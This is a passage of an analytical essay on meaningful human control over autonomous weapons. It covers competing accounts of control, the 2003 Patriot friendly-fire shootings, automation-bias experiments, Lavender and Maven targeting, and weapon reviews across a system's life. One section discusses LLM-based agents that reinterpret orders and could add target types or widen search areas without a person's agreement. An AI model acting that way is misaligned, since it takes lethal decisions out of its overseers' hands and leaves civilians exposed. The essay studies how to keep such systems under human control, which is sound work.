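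The rifle example shows mainly that people use "control" in two senses. The shooter has enough control to deserve the blame but not enough to direct where the bullets come down, which is what matters to anyone standing nearby. Miller notices a similar ambiguity, since "meaningful" control can mean control that works or control that leads to morally right actions. Control in Wood's sense is nearly enough to answer Sparrow, but it does much less for civilians, so an army that has it still has to show that using the weapon is acceptable. Wood's point about the law also has less force if the crew count as part of the system, because the law does expect them to respond to a school or a white flag.

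### Different control for different weapons

Amoroso and Tamburrini doubt that any single rule can suit all weapons, but they say people must play three roles whatever the weapon. Someone must be able to prevent disaster when the machine goes wrong, someone must be in a position to answer for crimes, and a moral agent must make the decisions about people's lives. How closely a person must be involved to fill these roles depends on what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works.

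They reject the Dutch government's view that commanders can exercise enough control while planning an attack. Control at that stage may be enough when commanders already know the target's position, but if a weapon looks for targets after launch, the situation may have changed by the time it finds one. At the other extreme, a rule against all autonomy would ban guns that shoot down missiles, and hardly anyone objects to those guns. Requiring a supervisor with a veto suits them, but with fast attacking weapons the supervisor could have only the appearance of control.

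They adapt a scale of five levels from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, running from most to least human control:

| Level | Who does what | Where Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Everywhere, as the default |
| 2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses | Everywhere, as the default |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it | Targets that people chose during planning, or attacks on people in places such as deserts and the high seas where no civilians are present |
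| 4 | Software selects and attacks, and a supervisor can stop it | Defence against objects such as missiles |
| 5 | Software selects and attacks with nobody involved after launch | Nowhere, unless the area and time are so small that people have in effect chosen the targets |

These permissions still have to satisfy the law. Levels 3 to 5 are also exceptions that states would have to agree on internationally, so a weapon that no agreement mentions would need level 1 or 2. This is stricter than the ICRC's proposal, which bans some weapons and sets conditions for the rest. The ship's gun would get level 4, and a person would have to choose every target for the drone in the city.

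The officer in the valley would probably have to change her plan. Her munition circles while it searches, which Amoroso and Tamburrini count as a reason for more control, and it searches fifteen kilometres for ninety minutes, which is not a tiny area or time. They use the Brimstone missile to show where they would draw the line. If a commander fires several missiles at a particular row of tanks and the missiles divide the tanks among themselves, she has chosen the targets. If she gives a missile a box on the map to search for something to hit, the link between her decision and the target is missing. An early version of the Brimstone could work only by itself. The Royal Air Force found that this did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so it had the missiles modified to let a person pick the target with a laser.

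Their approach puts the burden of proof on whoever wants less control, which is sensible when mistakes kill people. But it gives a lot of power to states that refuse to agree. A government that benefits from its enemy's weakness could block an exception for a weapon that would spare civilians. The rule also serves the officer in the valley badly if jamming has cut her link and her only alternative is to shell the site. A rule that defined what counts as a small area and a short time would help her more than a general promise that exceptions are possible.

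Miller is somewhat more permissive about supervised weapons. If too many aircraft attack at once for anyone to judge them one by one, he would let a weapon respond by itself, provided that a person can stop it when the response is about to begin and at any time afterwards. The person then judges the engagement as a whole. Miller finds it much harder to decide about a single attacker near civilians that is too fast for anyone to judge, because that case requires a separate judgement. He thinks the weapon could still be justified if missing the attacker would lead to a very large number of deaths.

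Like Amoroso and Tamburrini, Miller would ban weapons that nobody can override. He finds it difficult to see why anyone would design such a weapon, but an obvious reason is that an override needs a radio link, which can be jammed. The most important disagreement is therefore about weapons that have to work without a link.

### Can limits set beforehand be enough?

Wood defends those weapons. He thinks that requiring control over "individual attacks" amounts to a ban, because a weapon that nobody can supervise after launch could never meet the requirement. It might also rule out a missile that releases several warheads, since nobody can know the exact conditions each one will meet. He argues that people can have meaningful control by deciding beforehand what the weapon may attack, where, for how long and with which sensors. He borrows the writer Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy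 loop", in which people set the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out, and says that people need to be in the policy loop.

Suppose a soldier sends a weapon to destroy every armoured vehicle in one square of a map. According to Wood, the weapon hits each armoured vehicle because the soldier wanted it hit. If the soldier knows that the weapon sometimes confuses tanks with bulldozers, and so sends it at night when the builders are at home, the weapon remains under control even though a mistake is still possible. Wood compares this with throwing a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing. The soldier is still considered in control of the grenade, even though he cannot be sure that no civilians are inside.

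Wood is right that a person does not have to watch a weapon to answer for it. His charge of a disguised ban is less convincing against Roff and Moyes. They allow several strikes in one attack, and they accept that another system or process might provide timely intervention when a weapon is too fast for people, so a ship's gun could meet their standard. Some other critics openly want a ban. Wood reports that Human Rights Watch has said only a ban can guarantee meaningful control.

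The grenade comparison also leaves out that a grenade explodes within seconds, in a room the soldier has chosen, so there is little time for anything to change. Wood accepts that greater distance and longer delays call for more precautions, but denies that they remove control by themselves. He also says that users must be able to reasonably foresee the outcomes, and that responsible use requires narrow limits on area and time. By that standard, he too would reject the day-long search of a city, but he would call it a careless use of control, while Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would call it a lack of control. The disagreement about control could change the verdict in the valley, where Wood could allow the officer's ninety-minute search and Amoroso and Tamburrini probably could not.

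Wood also distinguishes systems that extend a person's will from systems that tempt people to hand over their judgement. He thinks a well-bounded autonomous weapon can be of the first kind. His main example of the second is decision-support software whose users come to trust its recommendations more than themselves, so that they press the button but no longer really decide. This is close to the second premise of Roff and Moyes. Wood's distinction implies that a weapon with nobody in the loop may sometimes carry out a person's decision more faithfully than one that requires approval before every shot.

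### Command, embedded judgement and mindfulness

Several writers would rather replace the phrase "meaningful human control". Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argue that "control" suggests micromanagement and will hold armies back as machines become more capable. In Australian military doctrine, command includes responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership. Control is narrower and concerns how others carry out orders. Many Western armies practise "mission command", in which a leader explains what she wants to achieve and leaves subordinates to work out how. Hepworth and colleagues want relations between humans and advanced machines to develop in this direction.

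This would change the requirement as well as the word. Under the main accounts of meaningful control, a commander must be able to foresee and limit a machine's effects but need not steer it, so the complaint about micromanagement is overstated. Mission command loosens that requirement for human subordinates because they share the commander's understanding, can tell her that an order makes no sense, and will answer for what they do. Hepworth and colleagues themselves judge that several principles of mission command apply to machines only in some respects. Adopting the word would change little if an army kept strict limits on targets, place and time, but people would have much less control if it gave machines the freedom that it gives a good lieutenant.

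Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* proposes looking for human judgement throughout a weapon's life. Designers exercise it when they choose training data, commanders when they set limits on a mission, and operators when they guide, watch or stop the weapon. The article argues that operators may have the least control of the three, although public debate treats them as the main safeguard.

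Embedded judgement keeps much the same requirement but applies it to more people, which is an improvement on looking only at the operator. The risk is that when many people each supply a little judgement, nobody understands the whole. A designer may assume that commanders will keep the weapon away from farms, while the commander assumes that the designer taught it to recognise tractors. Tracing requires at least one person who knows enough to notice the mistake. Just Security's article partly addresses this by asking states to specify who exercises judgement, when and where. Without such a list, embedded judgement could easily recreate the responsibility gap it is meant to close.

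Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, suggests "mindful" rather than "meaningful" control. He thinks "meaningful" is too vague and too passive, since an army could satisfy it with a checklist and a kill switch that nobody touches. A mindful user is present and undistracted, and notices when she is too tired or biased to judge well. The weapon's controls could help, for example by requiring her to check another source for signs of civilians before she can approve an attack.

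Requiring mindfulness would mean that the user must pay attention as well as have the power to intervene. This suits weapons that wait for approval. It is harder to apply to the munition in the valley, since the officer can think carefully before launch but has nothing to attend to afterwards if the link is gone. Holland Michel says that nobody can rush a mindful act, which makes the requirement hard to apply to a gun that has to fire within seconds. He also offers mindfulness as a standard for investigators, who could ask whether the user was attentive and whether she trusted the software too readily. Those are good questions, provided that investigators also ask who gave her a twelve-hour shift, so that they don't shift the blame to the most junior person involved.

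### Agents that interpret their orders

All these accounts assume that a person decides what the machine is supposed to do. That may not hold for AI agents built on large language models, which can work out for themselves what an order requires. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) describes agents that combine reports from many sensors and help manage a battle. A commander might tell an agent that there may be a hostage in one of several trucks and ask which one. The agent could search the camera feeds for the colour of the hostage's clothes, send another sensor to look more closely, and give a probable answer.

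An order such as "maintain air superiority over sector 7" leaves the agent much more to decide. It would break the order into smaller goals, such as finding threats and arranging interceptions, and reorder them when a new radar track appeared. Davidovic says it is unclear how far armies have got with such systems, but the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy calls for agents in battle management. The Pentagon's innovation unit then offered a $100 million prize for software that lets people direct groups of autonomous vehicles in plain language.

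Davidovic argues that these agents are useful because they take the initiative, interpret information, set their own intermediate goals and remember earlier experience, but that the same qualities make human judgement ineffective where they operate. For example, drone video might show four vehicles while a patrol reports a small convoy and an intercepted fuel request suggests a different number of trucks. An agent may take the mismatch as a sign of enemy activity and present a likely target. The officer who approves the attack then judges the agent's interpretation of the evidence, and she may never learn which reports it discounted. Davidovic concludes that armies cannot justifiably use some agents of this kind for lethal operations now or in the foreseeable future, though she considers a ban unrealistic.

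An agent might, however, respond to more of the relevant reasons than older software does, and so do better on tracking. Having learned from a great deal of human writing, it might even work out what the villagers' bedsheets mean. But it would probably do worse on tracing, because nobody could say beforehand how it would interpret the next ambiguous sign, or the order itself.

Human subordinates also interpret orders, and their commanders are still responsible for what they do. But a lieutenant who decides that "secure the village" includes shooting prisoners is himself a criminal, and his commander can explain what she expected of any decent officer. An agent that interpreted the order this way would resemble the aircraft that Sparrow imagined in 2007. The people who armed it and gave it a vague order would deserve blame for doing so, but it might still be very hard to prove in court that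 they intended or knew what would follow.

Whether such an agent falls below an acceptable minimum depends on what its interpretation can change. If it can add a type of target, enlarge the search area or start another attack without a person's agreement, it fails every account discussed here that sets a minimum, including Wood's, because people no longer set the policy that the weapon carries out. But an agent could be limited to drafting the settings. The officer could tell it to clear the radars from the valley, and it could propose a target profile, a boundary, a ninety-minute limit and a number of drones. The decision can still be hers if she understands these settings, can correct them and locks them before launch. She would also need information about the valley that the agent had not filtered, because otherwise she would be checking its plan against its own account of the facts.

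## How well people supervise machines

Governments often promise that a person will approve each attack or be able to stop it, but this protects civilians only if that person notices when the machine is wrong and acts in time.

### What a supervisor needs

A supervisor can't catch a machine's mistake without enough time to check and some information that doesn't come from the machine. If her screen labels a bulldozer as a tank, studying the label for longer won't reveal the error, but calling a patrol on that road might. She also has to understand the machine's weaknesses to know when to call. She has to be free to refuse as well, and she is hardly free if her superiors make her justify every refusal but never an approval.

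The political theorist Elke Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, lists similar conditions but doubts that people can meet them once artificial intelligence prepares their decisions. One of her examples is ATLAS, a US Army programme meant to let the crews of ground vehicles find and engage targets three times faster than they can by hand. The software gives the gunner a list of "objects of interest", and he decides which are hostile. Schwarz argues that such systems gradually leave less room for moral judgement, because they direct people's attention and narrow their options. But a gunner who doesn't have to search for vehicles could also have more time to examine the ones on the list. There is some evidence on whether people would use that time well.

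### Two friendly aircraft

The Patriot is an American air defence missile system. Its radar tracks objects in the sky, and its computer classifies each one by how it flies and whether it answers a coded radio query, known as identification friend or foe (IFF). According to MIT Technology Review, the crew see these classifications as icons on a screen. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that the manufacturer has described the system as automated, with a human override.

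In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry's findings, reports that a Patriot crew's screen showed the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radars, coming straight at them. The system sent an identification friend-or-foe (IFF) query and got no reply. The crew fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator. The Patriot crew had followed their rules of engagement, which allowed them to shoot at such a missile in self-defence.

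Early in April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. This time the computer had classified the jet as a ballistic missile, according to Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of these incidents. Its full report is classified, and the public summary doesn't describe what the F/A-18's attackers saw or how long they had. Much more is known about the crew that shot down the Tornado:

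| What a supervisor needs | What the crew had |
|---|---|
| Time | About a minute according to the Ministry of Defence, or less than ten seconds according to Hawley |
| Information independent of the machine | Very little, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they could reach headquarters only through a nearby battery |
| Understanding of its weaknesses | Very little, because they had trained on generic threats and not on identifying false alarms |
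| Freedom to refuse | They could hold fire, but they believed a missile was about to hit them and their training told them to engage early |

The two figures for time may measure different things, such as the whole encounter and the final decision to fire. The British inquiry thought a delay would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer would have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the crew had no way to know this, and waiting could have killed them if the icon was right.

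The inquiry also found faults that closer attention to the screen would not have revealed. The computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, not just the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery also lacked the codes for a second type of IFF that all coalition aircraft used.

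### Why the crews trusted the computer

Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, puts much of the blame on decisions made years earlier. Designers had automated what they could and left the rest to the operators, with little attention to whether people could do it. Tests had shown that the computer sometimes misclassified aircraft, but this was not incorporated into training. The Army's own inquiry called the Patriot "too lethal" for crews with such limited training. According to a briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the control officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track other air traffic had "atrophied".

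The crews had reason to trust the system, however. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the 30 days of the war but only nine enemy ballistic missiles that threatened the areas Patriot was defending. It estimated that the roughly 60 Patriot units in the region could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If there were two million such observations, two shootings of friendly aircraft would be a rate of one in a million. Yet American crews fired on only 11 targets, and two of those, or 18 per cent, were friendly.

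An operator who has watched a computer classify thousands of aircraft correctly will trust it, but before firing she needs to know how often it is right when it identifies something as a missile. She learns little about this from ordinary use, because missile alarms are rare.

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, though it accepted that largely automatic operation would be necessary under heavy missile attack. When the Army later tested upgraded software, Hawley's team found that conditions likely to cause friendly fire were still all too frequent. More control doesn't help much if the crew can't use it. Hawley concluded in CNAS's *Patriot Wars*, which Breaking Defense quotes, that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

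### Trusting too much and too little

In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts catalogue automated and autonomous features across air defence systems. They also examine the operators' role in several incidents, including the Patriot cases and the downing of three airliners (Iran Air 655 in 1988, Malaysia Airlines 17 in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines 752 in 2020). They treat the difficulties of human-machine interaction as common to air defence, which makes it harder to dismiss the Patriot crews as unusually careless.

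People who supervise machines can trust them too little as well as too much. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) say in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the combat system of the cruiser *Vincennes* had correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this. (Lauren Kahn, who studies military technology, is not the Kahn who wrote about dignity.) The Tornado's attackers showed something closer to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. A supervisor has to avoid both this and the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, which is rejecting a machine's advice even when it deserves trust.

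Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) partly attributes both the *Vincennes* and the Patriot shootings to flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software. He also discusses the destroyer *John McCain*, which hit an oil tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors. The US Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the navigation software. Investigators who stop at "human error" may therefore miss why the error was so easy to make.

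### An experiment with 9,000 people

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how often supervisors get things right, which accidents don't show. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* reports their experiment with about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants used a guide to aircraft features to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and only 10 or 7 seconds to answer.

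In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, which the researchers described as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. They made the advice right or wrong at random. In a control condition, participants received no advice.

People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. They did so most often when the adviser was a well-trained human, but when the adviser was still in training, they were more likely to follow an AI than a human. People who had done well during practice changed their answers less often. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent for those with the most.

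Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. That is plausible, but these percentages count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so they measure reliance on advice more than automation bias. Participants also had good reason to take advice, since they got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right on average, barely better than tossing a coin.

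### Are soldiers better at it?

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The analysis of mistakes used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture.

| | Civilians | Cadets |
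|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all trials with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of trials where it was wrong (model estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, as a share of all trials with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the civilians to follow wrong advice, and they responded to how well tested the adviser was, which the civilians hardly did. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may be the reason, but they can't prove it, because the cadets also knew more about AI, took part three years later and were much better at the task. The groups still differed in how they used advice after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI.

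The last row probably exaggerates how often people reject good advice. The civilians had 3,510 easier rounds in total, and about 45 per cent of these, or roughly 1,580, came with AI advice. The researchers analysed 1,592 rounds, which is close enough to suggest that they included rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant. If so, someone who was right from the start and kept her answer would count as rejecting correct advice.

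The cadets earned a few bonus points for taking part, and no lives depended on their answers. The experiment also tested only whether people act on bad advice, whereas someone who supervises an autonomous weapon is more likely to fail by doing nothing while it attacks the wrong target. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people judged harmful inaction less harshly than equally harmful action, so letting a weapon fire may feel less like a decision than ordering it to fire.

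People can become worse at supervising a machine as it becomes more accurate. According to research cited by Kahn and colleagues, people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Suppose software makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 recommendations and a reviewer catches 60 of them, so 40 get through. A better version makes only 10 mistakes, but the reviewer has stopped looking closely and catches one. Nine mistakes now get through instead of 40, but the reviewer contributed almost nothing to that improvement. An army that presented the reviewer's signature as a safeguard would be misleading people, even though its attacks had become more accurate.

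### Lavender and the 20 seconds

The best-known dispute about approvals given without real scrutiny concerns Lavender, a decision-support system that the Israeli military used in Gaza to search for suspected fighters. In April 2024 the magazine *+972* and the Hebrew news site Local Call cited intelligence officers who said that reviewers had often spent about 20 seconds on a person the system had marked before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify terrorists. It said that the system was a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts examined each target independently.

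Citing later *Washington Post* reporting, Kahn and colleagues think the claim that operators had only seconds for each review was probably wrong. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders were willing to accept. Outsiders can't easily settle how long the reviews took, because the officers were anonymous and the military had an interest in denying their account.

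If the officers were right, the reviewers' check was as worrying as the time they spent on it. Listening for a man's voice on a phone might reveal that the software had marked a woman by mistake, but not that it had marked a teacher because he had the same name as a fighter.

If Kahn and colleagues are right, the main decision came before the review, when someone chose how much doubt to accept. For example, a commander might accept a list of 1,000 names knowing that about 100 of them are probably wrong. He would understand the software's weakness and use it anyway, so this wouldn't be automation bias. But it would make the review more important, because only the reviewer could still save those 100 people. Telling her to trust the list would take away her freedom to refuse.

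### Targeting in the war with Iran

In the 2026 war with Iran, the US military reportedly used Maven, its AI targeting system, extensively. Kahn and colleagues, citing a Bloomberg report from March, say that information that used to take hours or days to reach senior commanders reached them in minutes. They consider such software an important part of how the United States could attack thousands of targets quickly. Davidovic adds that the war helped reveal how widely the US military was using large language models.

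These accounts support the claim that AI sped up targeting. They do not show that software chose targets without human approval, or how long people spent on each target or how often they rejected a recommendation. Speed alone doesn't show whether the reviews were careful, because a commander who gets information three hours sooner can use those hours to check it or to attack more targets.

When an army decides on 1,000 targets in a day, many people share the task, and a target may pass through several of them before it reaches a commander. Planners may also have studied a fixed target, such as an air base, for years before the war. A target can therefore get more attention than the 86 seconds it would get if one person took all 1,000 in turn without sleeping.

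The size of the staff makes an enormous difference. Kahn and colleagues report that a US Army corps using Maven before 2026 needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had relied on more than 2,000. If everyone works 12 hours, then for 1,000 targets:

- 2,000 people have 24 hours of working time for each target
- 20 people have about 14 minutes for each target
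- one commander who must approve them all has 43 seconds for each target

Software may now do most of what the other 1,980 people did, such as collecting and comparing reports. But some of those people might have noticed that a report was out of date or that a building was a school. The commander's approval means little, however large the staff is, if he has 43 seconds to decide and sees only a summary from the same system. He can still exercise judgement if he delegates routine cases to others who have time and decides the difficult ones himself.

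### What follows if an approval can be empty

Supporters and critics of autonomous weapons can agree that a person may approve an attack without properly checking it. Many critics conclude that armies should attack more slowly or attack fewer targets. If a proper check takes an hour, 20 reviewers working 12 hours each can handle 240 targets a day. An army that wants to attack 1,000 targets a day needs more than 80 reviewers or must give up some attacks. The critics' demand is reasonable when the target can wait, but not when a missile is already on its way.

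Others conclude that people should exercise their judgement before launch, when they have time to think. The Tornado case supports this view well. Given a week, someone could have narrowed the computer's criteria to fit the missiles Iraq was likely to use. The Defense Science Board also recommended safe return corridors for friendly aircraft. Either measure might have saved the Tornado without requiring the crew to recognise a false alarm in a minute or less. Wood's defence of weapons that work within limits set beforehand therefore looks stronger, since a last-second veto can add less control than it seems to.

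But the people who prepared the Patriot for war had time and still left the criteria too broad. Early judgement can miss things too, so a late check is worth keeping wherever the supervisor has time and an independent source of information. Early judgement can also become as hurried as the approvals it is meant to replace. The officer in the valley can think carefully about one area and one type of radar, but if she had to approve limits that an AI agent had drafted for 300 drones in an hour, she would have 12 seconds for each drone.

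## Control from design to withdrawal from service

The officer in the valley can choose an area, a time limit and a number of drones, but other people had decided most of what her loitering munition can do long before she saw it. Engineers chose which radio signals it can tell apart, testers decided how many trials were enough, and lawyers approved it for certain uses. After the mission, someone will decide what to learn from it and what to put in the next software update.

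Suppose nobody has noticed that the munition cannot distinguish the pulses of the military radar in its target profile from those of the weather radar at the civilian airfield at the end of the valley. People could discover this fault at nearly every stage of the munition's life, but the later they find it, the less they can do about it.

### The life of one weapon

| Stage | Who decides | What they can still change | Record they leave | Common failure |
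|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Military planners | Whether to have the weapon, and for which targets | Written requirements | They specify hits but not mistakes |
| Design and training data | Engineers | Sensors, software, radio link, timers | Design files, list of training data | The data contain few civilian objects |
| Testing | Test officials | Settings, and warnings about where not to use it | Results, including failures | The trials are too easy |
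| Legal review | Government lawyers | Conditions of use, or a refusal | A legal opinion, often secret | They review one use and the army adopts another |
| Purchase | Procurement officials | Contract terms, or the supplier | The contract | Price and delivery date matter most |
| Operator training | Instructors and commanders | What users know about its weaknesses | Course material, certificates | Users learn the controls but not the faults |
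| Authorisation of a mission | A commander, often with a lawyer | Target type, area, time, number, or another weapon | The order | She reuses the limits from the last mission |
| Activation | The officer who launches it | Whether to launch now | Time, settings, software version | Her information is out of date |
| Monitoring | A supervisor, if there is a link | Whether to recall it or narrow its area | Video and messages | The link fails or nobody is watching |
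| Deactivation | A supervisor or a preset timer | Whether the remaining drones can attack | Confirmation that each has stopped | A drone stays live on the ground |
| Investigation | Usually the force that used it | Rules, training and software for next time | A report | The explosion destroyed the data |
| Software update | Engineers, and whoever approves their work | Nearly everything that software controls | Version history, new test results | Correcting one fault creates another |
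| Withdrawal | The armed service that owns it | Whether anyone can use it again | Inventory, proof of disposal | Old stock goes to another army without its history |

The attack on the airfield is easiest to prevent when planners write the requirements. If they require only that the weapon find nine out of ten enemy radars, engineers have no reason to collect signals from weather stations. If they also set a maximum rate of attacks on civilian transmitters, engineers need recordings of those transmitters and testers know what to measure. In 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of these officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the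 department's responsible-AI guidelines. Ten projects are too few to estimate a general rate, and some were at an early stage, but requirements are also easiest to correct then.

Buyers can insist on changes because they can refuse to pay. SIPRI's *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026) states that procurement can put responsible AI into practice "only if deliberately structured to do so". It was written while many states were changing their procedures to buy military AI faster. SIPRI adds that suppliers need to know what their military customers expect. For the munition, a contract could give the army the manufacturer's test results, notice of every software change and the right to read the logs. If the army doesn't ask for these terms before it pays, it will have much less leverage to get them afterwards.

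The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs American agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially modify an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This should stop a supplier from changing a weapon's software without telling anyone. But a manufacturer that discovers the problem with weather radars also cannot switch the munitions off on its own, and has to persuade the government to act.

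The officer learns what the testers found only if her training covers it. If her instructors have told her about weather radars, she can look for one on the map and end the search area well short of the airfield. The training given to the Patriot crews of 2003 left out the misclassifications that tests had already revealed.

"Monitoring" can mean watching a mission or tracking how a weapon performs over months. A US targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 forecasts "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If the doctrine's forecast comes true, people watching missions will have to catch mistakes that a person approving each attack might catch now. Tracking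 performance over months will also matter more, but three of the ten officials in the KJZZ report didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment.

A loitering munition's memory is destroyed when it explodes, so investigators may never learn why it hit its target unless engineers designed it to transmit its last measurements and the transmission got through enemy jamming. At a minimum, investigators need its settings and software version from the moment of activation. A US defence bill would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Such reports would help most if they included the settings and software version.

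Withdrawal probably gets the least attention. An army may stop using the munition but leave 400 in a warehouse. Years later it may give them to an ally, with the old software and without the warning about weather radars.

### The weapons review

Under Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether it is indiscriminate by nature. They consider the weapon's normal or expected use, and don't have to predict every way someone might misuse it. The United States has not joined the protocol, but its own policy requires legal reviews.

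Each state reviews its own weapons. No international body checks the result, and the protocol doesn't oblige governments to publish it. As a result, outsiders often can't tell whether a government reviewed a weapon carefully or at all.

An autonomous weapon makes the reviewer's job harder. A lawyer who reviews a rifle can rely on the soldier to distinguish a fighter from a farmer. The loitering munition's software does part of that task, so the lawyer needs to know how often, and where, it confuses civilian transmitters with military ones. If the testers never flew the munition past a weather radar, the lawyer may approve it based on an error rate that is wrong for the valley.

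The best result may be an approval with conditions, such as use only against one model of radar and at least five kilometres from any civilian transmitter. An officer can follow these conditions without knowing much about the software. But they have to appear in her training, and preferably on the screen where she sets the search area, because she is unlikely to read a legal opinion before a mission.

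A weapon's software can change after its legal review. A 2006 ICRC guide advises states to review a weapon again if a modification alters its function. Correcting a spelling mistake on the control screen clearly doesn't require a new review, but changing two lines of code can matter more than fitting a new engine. For example, if the enemy changes its radar pulses, engineers may widen a munition's target profile to include the new pattern. The munition will then attack a larger set of signals, which may include weather radars that it used to ignore.

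If engineers release an update every two weeks and a full legal review takes 12 weeks, six newer versions will exist by the time the lawyers approve the first. The army must then use old software, use unreviewed software, or find a faster way to decide which updates need a full review.

The Pentagon has moved to speed up reviews of weapons that shoot down or disable drones. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reprints the Pentagon's announcement of a memo on these weapons. Under the memo, lawyers should generally finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, and the armed services will not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled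 counter-drone guidance*, reports that the defence secretary reissued what appears to be the same guidance in November.

A second review of an identical weapon for an identical use has no benefit, and many of these weapons attack uncrewed machines. The exception for changes that create a new risk is weak because people often learn whether a change to learned software is risky only by testing it. A review ordered only after a risk is identified may come too late. The memo also requires officials to document and explain any denial, but the announcement mentions no such duty for approvals, so an official with doubts and nine days left will find it easier to approve.

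### How the American senior review works

The best-known national procedure is in the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, President Trump told the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year after that. The last update before his order was in January 2023, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. No public report of a new version had appeared by early December 2026, though the Pentagon may have issued one without announcing it. In a letter released by his office, Senator Ruben Gallego warned against a revision that shortened testing or weakened safeguards.

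Under the 2023 text, the officer's munition would go through these steps:

1. *Is the weapon covered?* The directive excludes mines, cyber capabilities and unguided munitions, among other things. It covers the loitering munition.
2. *Is it autonomous?* The directive treats a model of radar as a type of target, not a specific target group, so the munition counts as autonomous rather than semi-autonomous.
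3. *Is it exempt?* Some supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed platforms or deployed uncrewed vehicles against objects don't need the review, and neither do weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects. A ship's gun would usually be exempt. The munition is not, because it goes looking for radars to destroy.
4. *May formal development begin?* The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve.
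5. *May the armed forces use it?* The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research official, and all three must approve again.

At each of the last two steps, the officials have to verify seven things:

| Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|
| The design allows appropriate levels of human judgement over force | Demonstrations have shown that the system, doctrine and training allow this |
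| The weapon can keep its attacks within the intended time and area, and otherwise stops or asks an operator | Trained operators can readily understand the controls and switch functions on and off |
| The design and planned use account for risks to non-targets | Training explains the weapon's limitations in realistic conditions |
| The design reduces the probability and consequences of failures | Safety and security measures are in place, with monitoring for changes in environment, data and use |
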